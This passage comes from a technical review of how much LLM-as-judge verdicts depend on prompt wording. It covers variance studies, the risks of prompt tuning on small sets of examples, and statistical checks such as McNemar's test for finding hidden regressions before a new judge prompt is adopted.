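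Averaging over judges helps, but the judges aren't independent. Seven of the 25 are from Alibaba, and models from one company tend to share training data and methods. When JudgeSense accounts for this, only the effects on coherence and factuality are reliably larger than two points, a threshold that was chosen after the first judge's results were known. The 25 judges also include no OpenAI models and few of the most capable models from other companies.

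Earlier versions of JudgeSense give different counts, and some of their conclusions no longer hold. The April 2026 version covered nine judges and 494 pairs of prompts, and reported that every judge changed about 37% of its factuality verdicts. But one of the five factuality templates asked whether the text contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of "yes" in the other four, and a judge that answered both versions correctly was counted as changing its verdict. Another version tested three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The latest version withdraws that claim and the data behind the 37% figure.

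A scoring error made the reversed template account for most of the measured inconsistency, which would have looked like evidence for a long tail over prompts. The latest version removes the error, but it still can't be used to compare one wording with another, because each pair of templates has its own items. If one pair shows more changes, that may be because its items are harder.

### The prompt's share in other studies

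Studies that apply every prompt to every item can separate the prompt's effect from the item's. In Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 psychology essays from three UK universities. Each model used 27 prompts, which combined three choices with three options each:

- **Criteria:** no marking criteria, short descriptions of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
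- **Calibration:** no information about the usual spread of marks, that information alone, or that information plus a warning that language models bunch their marks together.
- **Strategy:** give a mark directly, assess three aspects first, or settle on a grade band and then choose a mark within it.

For single essays, the prompt's effect was small, at 0.4% for GPT, 1.2% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. These are partial eta-squared values, which give the variation due to the prompt as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation. Corsi and colleagues say the values are small because essay quality accounts for most of the variation in marks. But when the same essays are marked repeatedly, this measure normally excludes differences between essays. If they calculated it that way, at least 98% of the remaining variation is in changes to an essay's marks that don't follow a shift shared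 by all essays. Some of that would be rerun noise, and the rest would come from prompts that raise the marks of some essays and lower those of others. The paper reports no reruns that would separate the two.

The much larger percentages in the abstract measure how much of the difference between prompts each choice explains. Corsi and colleagues calculated the typical error for each of a model's 27 prompts, then calculated how much of the variation in those 27 figures came from each of the three choices. The marking criteria explained 57% of it for Gemini, while the strategy explained 35% for GPT and 32% for Claude. A choice can explain most of the variation even when the prompts differ only slightly.

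The gaps between the best and worst setups at the three universities can't be attributed to prompts alone, because the best and worst setups also used different models. At one university, the best setup used Gemini and had a typical error of 5.84 marks, while the worst used Claude and had a typical error of 10.94. The worst setup was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, which would have had an error of 6.95.

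The gap between the best and worst prompts also tends to grow with the number of prompts tested. With 81 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest typically differ by nearly five standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for three draws. A five-mark gap among 81 draws therefore requires a standard deviation of only about one mark, and no long tail. Best-to-worst gaps aren't comparable between studies that used different numbers of prompts.

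Prompts had a larger effect in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026). Eleven open models used transcripts of 189 interviews to estimate each participant's answers to a standard depression questionnaire. Lin varied the wording of the task in five ways and the answer format in three (digits, letters, or letters in reverse order). Lin calculated scores from the probabilities the model gave to each answer instead of sampling one, so scores barely changed between reruns.

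The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, and stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5%. Prompt wording accounted for 7.7%, and its interaction with the model for 4.2%. The interaction between wording and participant accounted for only 0.3%, so a new wording mostly moved all participants' scores in the same direction. In Hardy and Kim's classroom study, by contrast, most of the prompt's effect was specific to particular lessons.

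The prompt's apparent importance here depends on what counts as part of the prompt. Counting only the wording gives 7.7%. The answer format accounted for 5.9%, and its interaction with the model for 15.8%. All the terms that involve wording or format, alone or combined with the model, add up to about 37%, which is more than the model's own share.

Lin also counted how many participants would be classified differently if one choice changed. The first column of figures uses the questionnaire's usual cut-off for possible depression. In the second, each setup selects the same number of participants, which removes differences in strictness.

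| Change | Decisions changed at the cut-off | Changed with equal numbers selected |
|---|---|---|
| Rate as a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |
| Answer as the participant would | 8% | 11% |
| Use tone and other indirect cues | 8% | 11% |
| Treat unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Digits instead of letters | 13% | 15% |
| Reverse the order of the letters | 20% | 21% |
| Use a different model | 35% | 25% |

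Three of the four wording changes had similar, fairly small effects, and one had an effect nearly three times as large. People call this pattern a long tail. But the instruction with the large effect, to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent, also changes the task, and a judge that follows it should give lower scores.

Decisions that change when the letters are reversed are harder to justify, because the question stays the same. Reversing the letters changed 20% of decisions in the median setup and at least 55% in a quarter of setups. The models had at most 21 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle letters better. Still, the result shows that a trivial edit can have a modest effect in most setups and a severe one in some.

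Putting these studies side by side shows how little the percentages have in common.

| Study | Judge prompts compared | Prompt's own share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and Kim | 3 | 2% | Squared error against learning gains |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | 9 | 1.2% | Overall scores for texts |
| Corsi and colleagues | 27 per model | 0.4% to 2.0% | Marks for the same essay (partial eta-squared) |
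| Lin | 5 wordings | 7.7% | Depression scores |

In all four, the average effect of the prompt is small. The figures can't be pooled, and none of them measures how bad the worst prompt is. When there are few prompts, a variance share mainly describes typical effects. For example, if 95% of prompts differ by about one point of accuracy and the other 5% lose ten points, the true standard deviation over prompts is about 2.4 points. But a study with three prompts will usually miss the bad ones and estimate it at about one point.

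### When the scoring method creates the sensitivity

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known paper arguing that prompt sensitivity is overstated, varies the prompt of the model being tested, whereas all the studies discussed so far in this section vary the judge's prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each under 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers both with the usual automatic rules and with an LLM judge that had the correct answer to compare against.

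The usual scoring rule for multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and checks which option it assigns the highest probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under this rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the LLM judge did the scoring, the standard deviation was half a point. The model had been answering consistently, but the rule often failed to identify its answers.

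Hua and colleagues also ranked four open models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from about 0.30 with the automatic rule to 0.92 with the LLM judge. With only four models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means the order rarely changed by more than one swap. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, because the automatic rule there accepted equivalent answers.

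Stable averages again hid changes on individual questions. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, this happened on 7 of the 50 questions, although its accuracy on the whole benchmark barely changed.

The result from Hua and colleagues is good evidence that crude scoring inflated some earlier estimates of prompt effects on the models being tested. The April version of *JudgeSense* cites one study in which formatting changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 points. But Hua and colleagues didn't vary the judge's instructions. They replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly the same accuracies, which shows that two judges with an answer key agree. A judge without an answer key has a harder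 task, and its instructions have more influence on what it looks for.

*Brittlebench*, which varies the tested model's prompt, is a reason not to dismiss the problem. It treats wording as a real source of variation in results, although its estimate is only an upper bound. Hua and colleagues' argument also concerns tested models, so both could be right without showing how much judges depend on their own instructions.

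The warning about scoring also applies to judges, because a program has to read their verdicts. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent excess of 15.8 points on relevance, the highest of any judge on that task. But 32.7% of its replies were unreadable under one wording and 12.2% under the other. It also declined to answer about a quarter of the time, probably because the passages were about Covid-19. JudgeSense therefore leaves this result out of its averages. Developers can't ignore it as easily, because they lose any verdict their program can't read.

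### How many prompts it takes to find a bad one

Suppose that a share $q$ of all reasonable judge prompts are bad, in the sense that they lower accuracy by more than a team can accept. If the team tries $n$ prompts chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is bad is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If 5% of prompts are bad ($q = 0.05$), a random sample of three has only a 14% chance of including at least one bad prompt. The chance reaches about 50% with 14 prompts and 95% with 59.

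| Prompts tried | Chance of a bad one if 5% are bad | Chance if 1% are bad | Highest share still plausible if none was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 63% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% | 19% |
| 27 | 75% | 24% | 11% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 5% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1% |

The last column shows how large the share of bad prompts could still be when every prompt tried has worked well. If three prompts all work well, the share could be as high as 63%, because at that level there would still be a 5% chance of picking three good ones. A team that has tried 59 random prompts without a failure can be fairly confident that no more than about 5% are bad.

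The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population the team cares about. Fifty-nine rewrites of one prompt by the same author are likely to share its faults. If the original prompt doesn't specify how to judge an incomplete answer, no faithful rewrite will either. Corsi and colleagues' 27 prompts are also less varied than 27 independent prompts would be, because they recombine the same nine options.

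The kind of prompts sampled matters as much as the number. "Reasonable prompts" could mean light rewordings of one instruction or anything a competent colleague might write from scratch. A team that will only make small edits needs to sample small edits. If other laboratories will adapt a benchmark, the relevant prompts vary in rating scale, format and level of detail, and a larger share of them are probably bad.

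Recognising a bad prompt also takes enough test items. On a 500-item test with 20% churn, chance alone moves accuracy by about two points, so a real loss of three points is easy to miss. Chance can also make a good prompt look bad. If 100 prompts were all exactly 80% accurate and each was tested on a separate random set of 100 items, the worst would typically score about 70%. Using the same items for every prompt reduces this problem, and retesting the worst prompts on new items shows whether they are really bad.

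Rerunning one prompt reduces noise between runs, but it doesn't show how the judge would behave under other instructions, so it doesn't help find bad prompts. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges scored proposed solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, and each judge repeated its scoring 64 times. Using the 64 calls for 64 independently written prompts instead would give a 96% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%. But with only one call per item and prompt, a prompt's effect on a single item would be indistinguishable from noise.

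### Estimating the distribution from fewer verdicts

Testing 100 prompts on 500 items takes 50,000 verdicts. PromptEval, a method that Polo and colleagues published in 2024, estimates how scores are distributed across prompts from a small fraction of the prompt-item pairs. It was designed for prompts given to the models being tested, rather than to judges, and its main results are for that use. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it estimated how accuracy varied across 100 templates with about as many evaluations as testing two templates in full.

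The method relies on the fact that some items are easier than others. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct result for prompt $p$ on item $i$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_p$ is how well the prompt works and $\beta_i$ is how hard the item is. Each prompt gets a different small sample of items. If a prompt scores badly on items that most other prompts get right, the method lowers its estimate of $\theta_p$. If the items were hard for every prompt, it makes less of the poor score. It then predicts the missing results, combines them with the observed ones to estimate each prompt's accuracy, and reads off quantiles such as the median or the worst 5%.

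In the same proportions, a judge test with 100 prompts and 500 items would need about 1,000 verdicts, or ten per prompt. Ten verdicts alone would estimate a prompt's accuracy with an error of about 13 points, so nearly all the precision would have to come from what the prompts have in common.

Polo and colleagues also apply PromptEval to LLM judges, with the judge's instructions as the prompts. This helps a team see how much an aggregate score depends on the wording it chose, but it is less useful for finding hidden gains and losses. In the equation, a better prompt raises the chance of success on every item, so no prompt can be good for one kind of item and bad for another. Two prompts with the same accuracy look equally good, even if they get different items wrong. The quantiles also cover only the prompts on the list, so a list of 100 light rewordings can't show the effect of a new answer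 format.

### Why a few large effects don't establish a heavy tail

Finding one or two very bad prompts would show that they exist, but not how quickly such prompts become rarer as their effects grow. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large effects remain fairly common. Often the share of effects larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$, where a smaller exponent $a$ means a heavier tail.

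A standard way to estimate $a$ is to take the $k$ effects above some threshold $x_0$ and calculate

$$\hat{a} = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln(x_j/x_0)}.$$

Suppose five prompts have effects above the threshold and the estimate of $a$ is 2. Even if the power law is exactly right, the 95% interval for $a$ runs from about 0.65 to 4.1, so effects twice as large could be anywhere from 1.6 to 17 times rarer. Five large effects would also fit many distributions that aren't power laws.

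Narrowing the interval for the shape of the tail to within about 20% of the estimate takes roughly 100 effects above the threshold. If the threshold marks the worst 5% of prompts, that means testing about 2,000 prompts, far more than it takes to find one bad prompt.

A power law can't hold for arbitrarily large changes in accuracy, since no prompt can lower it by more than 100 points. The largest effects known so far also don't seem to come from the tail of one smooth distribution. ChatGPT's accuracy collapsed under jailbreaks because it refused to answer. The reversed template in the early JudgeSense swapped the meaning of "yes" and "no". In Lin's study, small models mixed up reversed letters, and in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's, the largest shift in toxicity ratings depended on a scale with zero in the middle. If bad prompts fail for a few separate reasons, a fitted curve will be little help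 in predicting the next failure. Checking directly for refusals, unreadable replies, reversed labels and ambiguous scales is likely to find more of them.

### Whether anyone has shown a long tail over judge prompts

None of the studies described here has directly shown a long tail of prompt effects. The long tail that Hardy and Kim report reflects uncertainty from using three prompts. JudgeSense has five wordings per task but can't compare them. Yorke tested eight setups and Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine strategies, which in both cases were deliberately different from one another. Corsi and colleagues tested 81 setups but emphasise the best and worst, and the gap between those could exist without a long tail.

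The April version of JudgeSense describes a more promising design by Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), who studied LLM judges of search results. They collected 90 prompts, half from human experts and half from language models, with 30 for each of three ways of judging relevance. A set of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one prompt from the worst 5%, but it is far too small to measure the shape of the tail of the distribution of prompt effects.

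There is evidence that most small edits to a judge prompt have modest effects on average, but that some plausible changes to the format or criteria have much larger ones. This justifies testing a new prompt before using it, but it is not enough to estimate how often a new prompt will perform badly.

A direct test would need a few hundred prompts for the same task, written by many different authors. Each judge would have to apply every prompt at least twice to the same set of items, all with reliable correct verdicts. With 300 prompts, 500 items and two runs, a single judge would produce 300,000 verdicts. By comparison, JudgeSense recorded 31,194 calls across all 25 of its judges. A sampling method like PromptEval could reduce the number of verdicts needed to find the worst prompts. Researchers could then run only those prompts in full to see which items they cause judges to get wrong.

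## What happens when a judge prompt is tuned on a small set of examples

Most teams start with one prompt, look at its mistakes and edit it until the score looks good, rather than testing dozens of independent prompts. The editing often improves the judge, but usually by less than the gain in score, and any new errors tend to fall on items that nobody checked.

### How the usual loop favours isolated gains

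Suppose a team has 50 answers with verdicts from human experts, and the judge agrees with the experts on 40. The team reads the ten errors, edits the prompt to fix them and runs the judge again. If accuracy rises, the team keeps the edit and moves on to the remaining errors.

One of the judge's errors is on an answer that gives a price in the wrong currency, so the team adds a rule about currencies. Only one item in 200 has this problem, but the sample happened to include one. The rule also causes errors on 2% of the items that the judge used to get right. On the 50 sample items, the rule corrects one verdict and has a 45% chance of spoiling none of the 40 correct ones. If it spoils none, the score rises from 80% to 82%, and the team keeps the rule. In use, the rule corrects 0.5% of verdicts and spoils 1.6%, so accuracy falls by about one point.

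If the rule spoils a verdict in the sample, the score doesn't rise and the team drops the rule. The team therefore keeps only the edits whose new errors happen to fall outside the sample. After five such edits, the team would measure 90% accuracy on the sample, while accuracy in use would have fallen by about five points. A larger sample makes the team much less likely to keep a harmful edit. With 500 items, the same rule would typically correct two or three verdicts and spoil eight.

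Some failures also disappear without any edit to the prompt. If the judge always gets 35 of the 50 items right, always gets five wrong, and is right half the time on the other ten, a typical run has ten errors. Rerunning the old prompt on just those ten corrects two or three of them. A team that retests only the failing items would credit its edit with these corrections. It would also miss the two or three items that the judge first got right by luck and would get wrong in a full rerun.

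The final score has the same weakness as the edits because the same items were used to come up with the edits, choose which ones to keep, and evaluate the resulting prompt.

### The best of 20 equally good prompts

A team can overestimate its prompt even if nobody reads a single item. Suppose it writes 20 prompts that are all exactly 77% accurate and tests each on a separate random set of 200 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

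$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{200}} \approx 0.030,$$

or three points. The team picks the prompt with the highest score. Messing gives the expected inflation from picking the best of $K$ noisy scores as

$$\mathrm{E}[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)]\cdot\sigma,$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard error. For 20 draws, the expected maximum is 1.87, so the best score is about 5.6 points too high on average. The winning prompt appears to be nearly 83% accurate, but on new items it would be 77% accurate, like the other 19.

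In practice, teams usually test all their prompts on the same items, which makes the inflation smaller. An easy set of items raises every prompt's score together and doesn't affect which one wins. Only the items that some prompts get right and others get wrong can do that. If two prompts typically differ in correctness on a share $c$ of the $n$ items, the inflation for 20 equally good prompts is about

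$$1.87\sqrt{\frac{c}{2n}}.$$

With 200 items, this gives:

| Items on which two prompts differ in correctness | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 35% (the same as with separate items) | 5.6 points |
| 20% | 4.2 points |
| 10% | 3.0 points |
| 5% | 2.1 points |

The share $c$ is the churn between two prompts, including churn from rerun noise. High churn therefore makes it easier to pick a prompt that was just lucky, even though the prompts have the same average accuracy. The calculation assumes that every pair of prompts differs on about the same share of items. If some prompts are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real and the inflation is usually smaller.

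The inflation depends more on the number of items than on the number of prompts. With 20 prompts tested on separate sets of 200 items, it is 5.6 points. Testing 100 prompts instead raises it to 7.5 points. Cutting each set to 50 items, still with 20 prompts, doubles it to about 11 points.

### Showing the optimiser what its last edit broke

Mitra and Mahmud built an automatic version of the tuning loop that tracks losses that would otherwise go unnoticed. They tuned prompts for models that perform tasks rather than for judges, but the loop is the same.

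They split each data set into three parts. GPT-5, the optimiser, gets every right and wrong answer on the first part, the "mining" items, and rewrites the prompt. From the second round on, it also gets a list of the recoveries and regressions that its previous edit caused on the mining items and on the second part, which is used for validation. The program continues from the new prompt even if it did worse. After at most three rounds, in most runs, the program returns the version with the highest validation accuracy. The third part is a test set that is not used in the tuning.

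The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the seven runs outside MMLU.

| Task | Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Hearsay law | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 |
| Following format rules | GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 |
| Following format rules | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 |
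| Removing private details | GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 |
| Removing private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 |

These runs gained an average of 15.0 points on validation and 8.9 on the test. Across all 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, including those on MMLU subjects, the average gains were 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of the 17 runs, but in three of those 12, test accuracy fell by one item.

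Choosing the prompt with the best validation score could by itself produce a sizeable validation gain. The hearsay runs had only 25 validation items. If three equally good prompts differed in correctness on a quarter of those items, the best score would be about six points too high on average. The test sets are small too, with 30 to 49 items in these seven runs, so no single row of the table is reliable.

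Tuning the prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini replaced a one-sentence hearsay instruction with a six-step legal procedure. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On the test set, the new prompt corrected seven wrong answers but made six correct ones wrong, a net gain of one. A developer who saw only the validation score would have overestimated the improvement.

Mitra and Mahmud also measured the effect of letting test items leak into the tuning. They used an earlier version of the optimiser to tune a hearsay prompt. When the optimiser did not see the 64 test items, the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 47. When it received those items as feedback, the number rose to 61, an accuracy of 95%. A team that tunes and grades a judge on the same items has the same leak.

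To test whether the list of recoveries and regressions helps, Mitra and Mahmud ran the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini ten more times, five with the list and five without. All ten runs started from the same first-round prompt and continued for two rounds.

| Average over five runs | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining items that changed, per round | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Mining items that regressed, per round | 1.4 | 2.5 |
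| Net gain in mining items, per round | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Test items that changed, per run | 14.2 | 17.2 |
| Change in validation accuracy | +4.8 points | +2.4 points |
| Change in test accuracy | −5.3 points | −5.7 points |

The list reduced churn on the mining items by about 40%, with nearly the same net gain. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.024), although Mitra and Mahmud did not correct for making several comparisons. The two groups started the third round from different prompts, but the second round alone shows a similar gap, with 3.8 items changed with the list and 6.2 without it. The optimiser also got extra instructions along with the list, so the list may not account for the whole reduction.

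Neither group improved on the test set. The list showed the optimiser which visible items its edits had broken, and churn clearly fell on the visible items. On the test set, about 14 to 17 of 49 outcomes still changed, and the difference between the groups was within the normal variation between runs. An optimiser can use such a list to protect known items without learning a better general rule.

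### The same kind of edit can help one task and harm another

If certain kinds of edit reliably improved prompts, a team could choose edits by type and rely less on its small sample. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such patterns in the records of automatic optimisers. These optimisers were also tuning task prompts rather than judge prompts, in this case for reasoning problems.

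The main analysis covers 2,095 prompt edits and the change in accuracy after each one. GPT-4o rated the prompts before and after each edit on 12 features, such as how much the prompt asks the model to monitor its own reasoning. Gong and Wen then compared edits that increased a feature with edits that didn't. They also searched the text each edit added for phrases such as "make sure to" or "briefly".

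The table gives the associated difference in accuracy, in percentage points. Bold figures remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

| Edit | Commonsense | Mathematics | Logic | Multi-step questions | Sequential tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More self-monitoring | −1.9 | −2.9 | +1.9 | −1.9 | **+6.2** |
| More irrelevant material | +3.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.7 | **−6.0** |
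| Reminders such as "make sure to" | +1.1 | **−10.3** | −2.5 | −4.4 | −0.5 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | −1.1 | 0.0 | **−8.3** | +1.2 | +1.1 |

Every row contains both gains and losses, but no row has both a reliable gain and a reliable loss. For example, asking for more self-monitoring was associated with a clear gain on sequential tasks, but its losses on other tasks could be due to chance. The data are therefore stronger evidence that an edit's effect depends on the task than that the same edit helps one task and harms another.

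The study is observational because the optimisers chose the edits. An optimiser may add a reminder after a prompt fails, and the next score may then be low because the task was hard, not because of the reminder. Gong and Wen reduced this problem by weighting the pairs so that edits with and without a feature had similar starting prompts, models and data sets, but they couldn't adjust for all the information available to the optimiser. Optimisers also tend to change several things in one edit, so the effect of a reminder is hard to separate from that of the text added with it.

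The detailed results are also less consistent than the summary suggests. Gong and Wen check GPT-4o's ratings against simple text statistics, using prompt length to check its ratings of irrelevant material. But on sequential tasks, longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points, and more irrelevant material with a loss of 6.0. The large loss from reminders in mathematics comes mostly from one set of arithmetic problems. Average accuracy on the mathematics tasks was already 97%, so edits could lower it much more than raise it.

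A reminder is probably the most common fix people add to a judge prompt after seeing an error. Gong and Wen measured correct answers to reasoning problems, so it is unknown whether reminders have similar effects on judges.

### Tuned judges on unseen items

Two studies have tuned prompts for judges specifically, and both tested the results on items that the tuning hadn't used.

*HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) searches over eight components of a judge prompt, including the rating scale, the number of human-rated examples, the criteria and the order of the parts. The options for these components combine to make 12,960 possible prompts. The search starts from a prompt used with MT-Bench and changes one component at a time, which gives a first estimate of how much each option helps. It then keeps the five best prompts and varies them, favouring options that have done well so far. It tests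 71 prompts in total and returns the best.

The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, rated summaries, conversations, stories and short descriptions of hotels and restaurants, each for qualities such as coherence or naturalness. Wen and colleagues ran a separate search for each quality in each data set, using half of the data set for the search and the other half for the test. They measured the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings.

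On the unseen half, the correlation was on average 29.4% higher in relative terms than with the starting prompt. It rose for both judges on all 18 combinations of data set and quality. On Topical-Chat, a set of conversations, GPT-4o-mini's average correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.74. Picking the best of 71 prompts must have inflated the scores on the search half, but that can't explain the gains on the unseen half.

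APE, another tuning method in the same comparison, did less well. It uses a language model to rewrite the whole prompt and keeps the versions that score best. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, APE's prompts had slightly lower average correlations than the starting prompt on two of the five data sets. These figures come from a single run, but they show that a judge prompt can score best on the tuning items and still bring no improvement elsewhere.

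Wen and colleagues also tested the components one by one with GPT-4o-mini on Topical-Chat, and some of the results contradicted earlier advice. Asking the judge to first write down what a good answer to each item would need, a recommended technique, made it agree less with people. Chain of thought, which another study had found important, made almost no difference.

A component's average benefit was also a poor predictor of its benefit in a particular case. Over all the searches, including ten human-rated examples was better than average for GPT-4o-mini and worse than average for Qwen. For both judges, the spread across tasks was about twice the size of the average effect.

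A prompt tuned on one data set often worked on another if the judge was rating the same quality, such as coherence. Qwen's coherence prompt tuned on summaries had a correlation of 0.52 on stories, compared with 0.46 for the starting prompt and 0.54 for a prompt tuned on stories. But these correlations don't show how many texts the judge rated less accurately after tuning.

Random halves of one data set contain the same mix of cases, but the cases a judge scores in use can change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this by presenting items in a fixed order, in streams of 500. Their program retuned the judge's prompt up to six times per stream, using only items that had already appeared, so the judge scored new items after each round of tuning. The items came from German and English conversations with shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias,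 toxicity and personalisation. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4.

In some streams, the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. For one type of stream, the next table shows how much lower the judge's error was with the tuned prompt than with the untuned one. A negative figure means the tuned judge was worse.

| Judge and tuning method | Just before the change | Just after it | After the next retuning | At the end |
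|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, rewritten scoring rubric | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT, rewritten prompt plus chosen examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma, rewritten scoring rubric | 59% | −11% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma, chosen examples only | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

The rubrics gave the largest improvements before the change but did worse than no tuning after it. A rubric that closely fits the first 163 items may describe what those items have in common and miss what matters for judging later ones. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this plausible but say their experiment doesn't prove it. For Gemma, choosing which rated examples to include in the prompt gave a smaller improvement that persisted after the change.

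By the end, all the tuning methods in the table did better than the untuned prompt. But each figure is a median of only three streams from one benchmark. The program also received a human rating for every item as soon as the judge had scored it, which few real systems could provide. Kleinkop and colleagues chose these methods from 23 setups they had already compared on the same benchmark, so the results may make the methods look slightly better than they are.

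### Choosing the prompt that gives the desired result

In all these studies, researchers tune the prompt for correct answers or agreement with human ratings. But a researcher who uses a language model to label texts can also choose a prompt, deliberately or not, because it gives an interesting result. Baumann and colleagues (2025) call this "LLM hacking" in *Large Language Model Hacking*, which covers 37 labelling tasks. According to Messing, they found that 31% of the hypotheses tested with labels from leading models led to a wrong conclusion when the model and prompt varied. Someone who deliberately searched for a suitable setup could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

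These percentages reflect the choice of model and prompt together, so they don't show how often a new prompt alone would change a study's conclusion. Labelling texts for research is similar to judging, but the outcome measured here is the result of a statistical test. A few changed labels can move a borderline result across the significance threshold, while a strong effect may remain significant even if many labels change.

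More data doesn't necessarily protect against this kind of selection. Messing estimated how much a developer would gain on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, by submitting 27 variants of a model and reporting only the best. With 4,676 matches in total, the expected gain was 45 rating points with human voters and 56 if one LLM judge with one prompt replaced them. With 3,464 votes for each model, the projected gain fell to 10 points with human voters but only to 41 with the single judge. Extra matches don't remove the errors specific to that judge and prompt, so the developer can still exploit them.

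## How to detect hidden losses before adopting a new judge prompt

A new judge prompt can raise overall accuracy while doing much worse on an important kind of case. Comparing the old and new prompts' verdicts item by item will often reveal a loss that their overall accuracy figures don't show.

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to pass or fail its support assistant's answers. The judge passes too many incomplete answers, so the team adds an instruction to fail any answer that doesn't deal with every part of the question. Experts have already labelled 1,000 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The old prompt matches their labels on 800 and the new one on 812, a small overall gain in accuracy that includes a fall from 80% to 43% on 60 of the answers.

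### Change only the prompt

The team first saves the 1,000 items with the assistant's answers and uses them to test both prompts, because if the answers changed, a changed verdict might only reflect a different answer. Both tests also use the same dated version of the judge model, the same temperature and output limit, and the same program to read the verdicts. The team reruns the old prompt instead of reusing last month's verdicts, and alternates between the prompts so that any change in the provider's service affects both.

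The team also needs to decide in advance how to count replies that its program can't read. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one answer in each pair known to be correct. One judge, Qwen3-4B, gave a readable verdict only 44% of the time. It often kept writing until it ran out of space, or started solving the programming problem itself. The study's accuracy figures leave these cases out. With that method, if a new prompt stops a judge from answering hard cases, its accuracy can rise even though the judge is no better. Counting unreadable replies as wrong keeps all the items in the comparison.

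### Run each prompt at least twice

One run of each prompt shows which verdicts changed, but not how many would have changed if the same prompt had been rerun. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that a single run gives only the sum of the prompt-by-item interaction $(\alpha\phi)_{ip}$ and the rerun noise $\rho_{ipr}$.

A second run separates them, because everything except the noise is the same in both runs and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

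$$\sigma_\rho^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(Y_{ip1} - Y_{ip2})^2\big].$$

The second run measures noise only if the model generates new replies. In the same study, the service that passed requests to the models initially returned a stored copy of the first reply for 99.8% of the repeats. The noise appeared to be zero, and only the identifiers attached to the replies revealed the problem. A team should switch caching off and check that repeated calls have different identifiers.

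Repeated runs are mainly useful for measuring noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that, for comparing systems with a fixed number of calls, one run with more items and more judges was always better than repeated runs. The support team needs 4,000 calls to run each of its two prompts twice on 1,000 items. If it only wanted a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy, it would do better to use the 2,000 calls for the second runs on 1,000 new items instead, provided it had labels for them.

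### The two-by-two table and McNemar's test

The team takes the first run of each prompt and counts the items by whether the verdict was right before and after the change.

| | Right with new prompt | Wrong with new prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with old prompt | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong with old prompt | 52 | 148 | 200 |
| Total | 812 | 188 | 1,000 |

The two accuracies come from the totals, while the 52 recoveries and 40 regressions are inside the table.

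McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether the imbalance between recoveries and regressions is larger than chance would explain. If the two prompts are equally accurate overall, a changed item is as likely to be a recovery as a regression, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ recoveries and $c$ regressions, the difference $b - c$ then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$, so the test statistic is

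$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{52-40}{\sqrt{92}} \approx 1.25.$$

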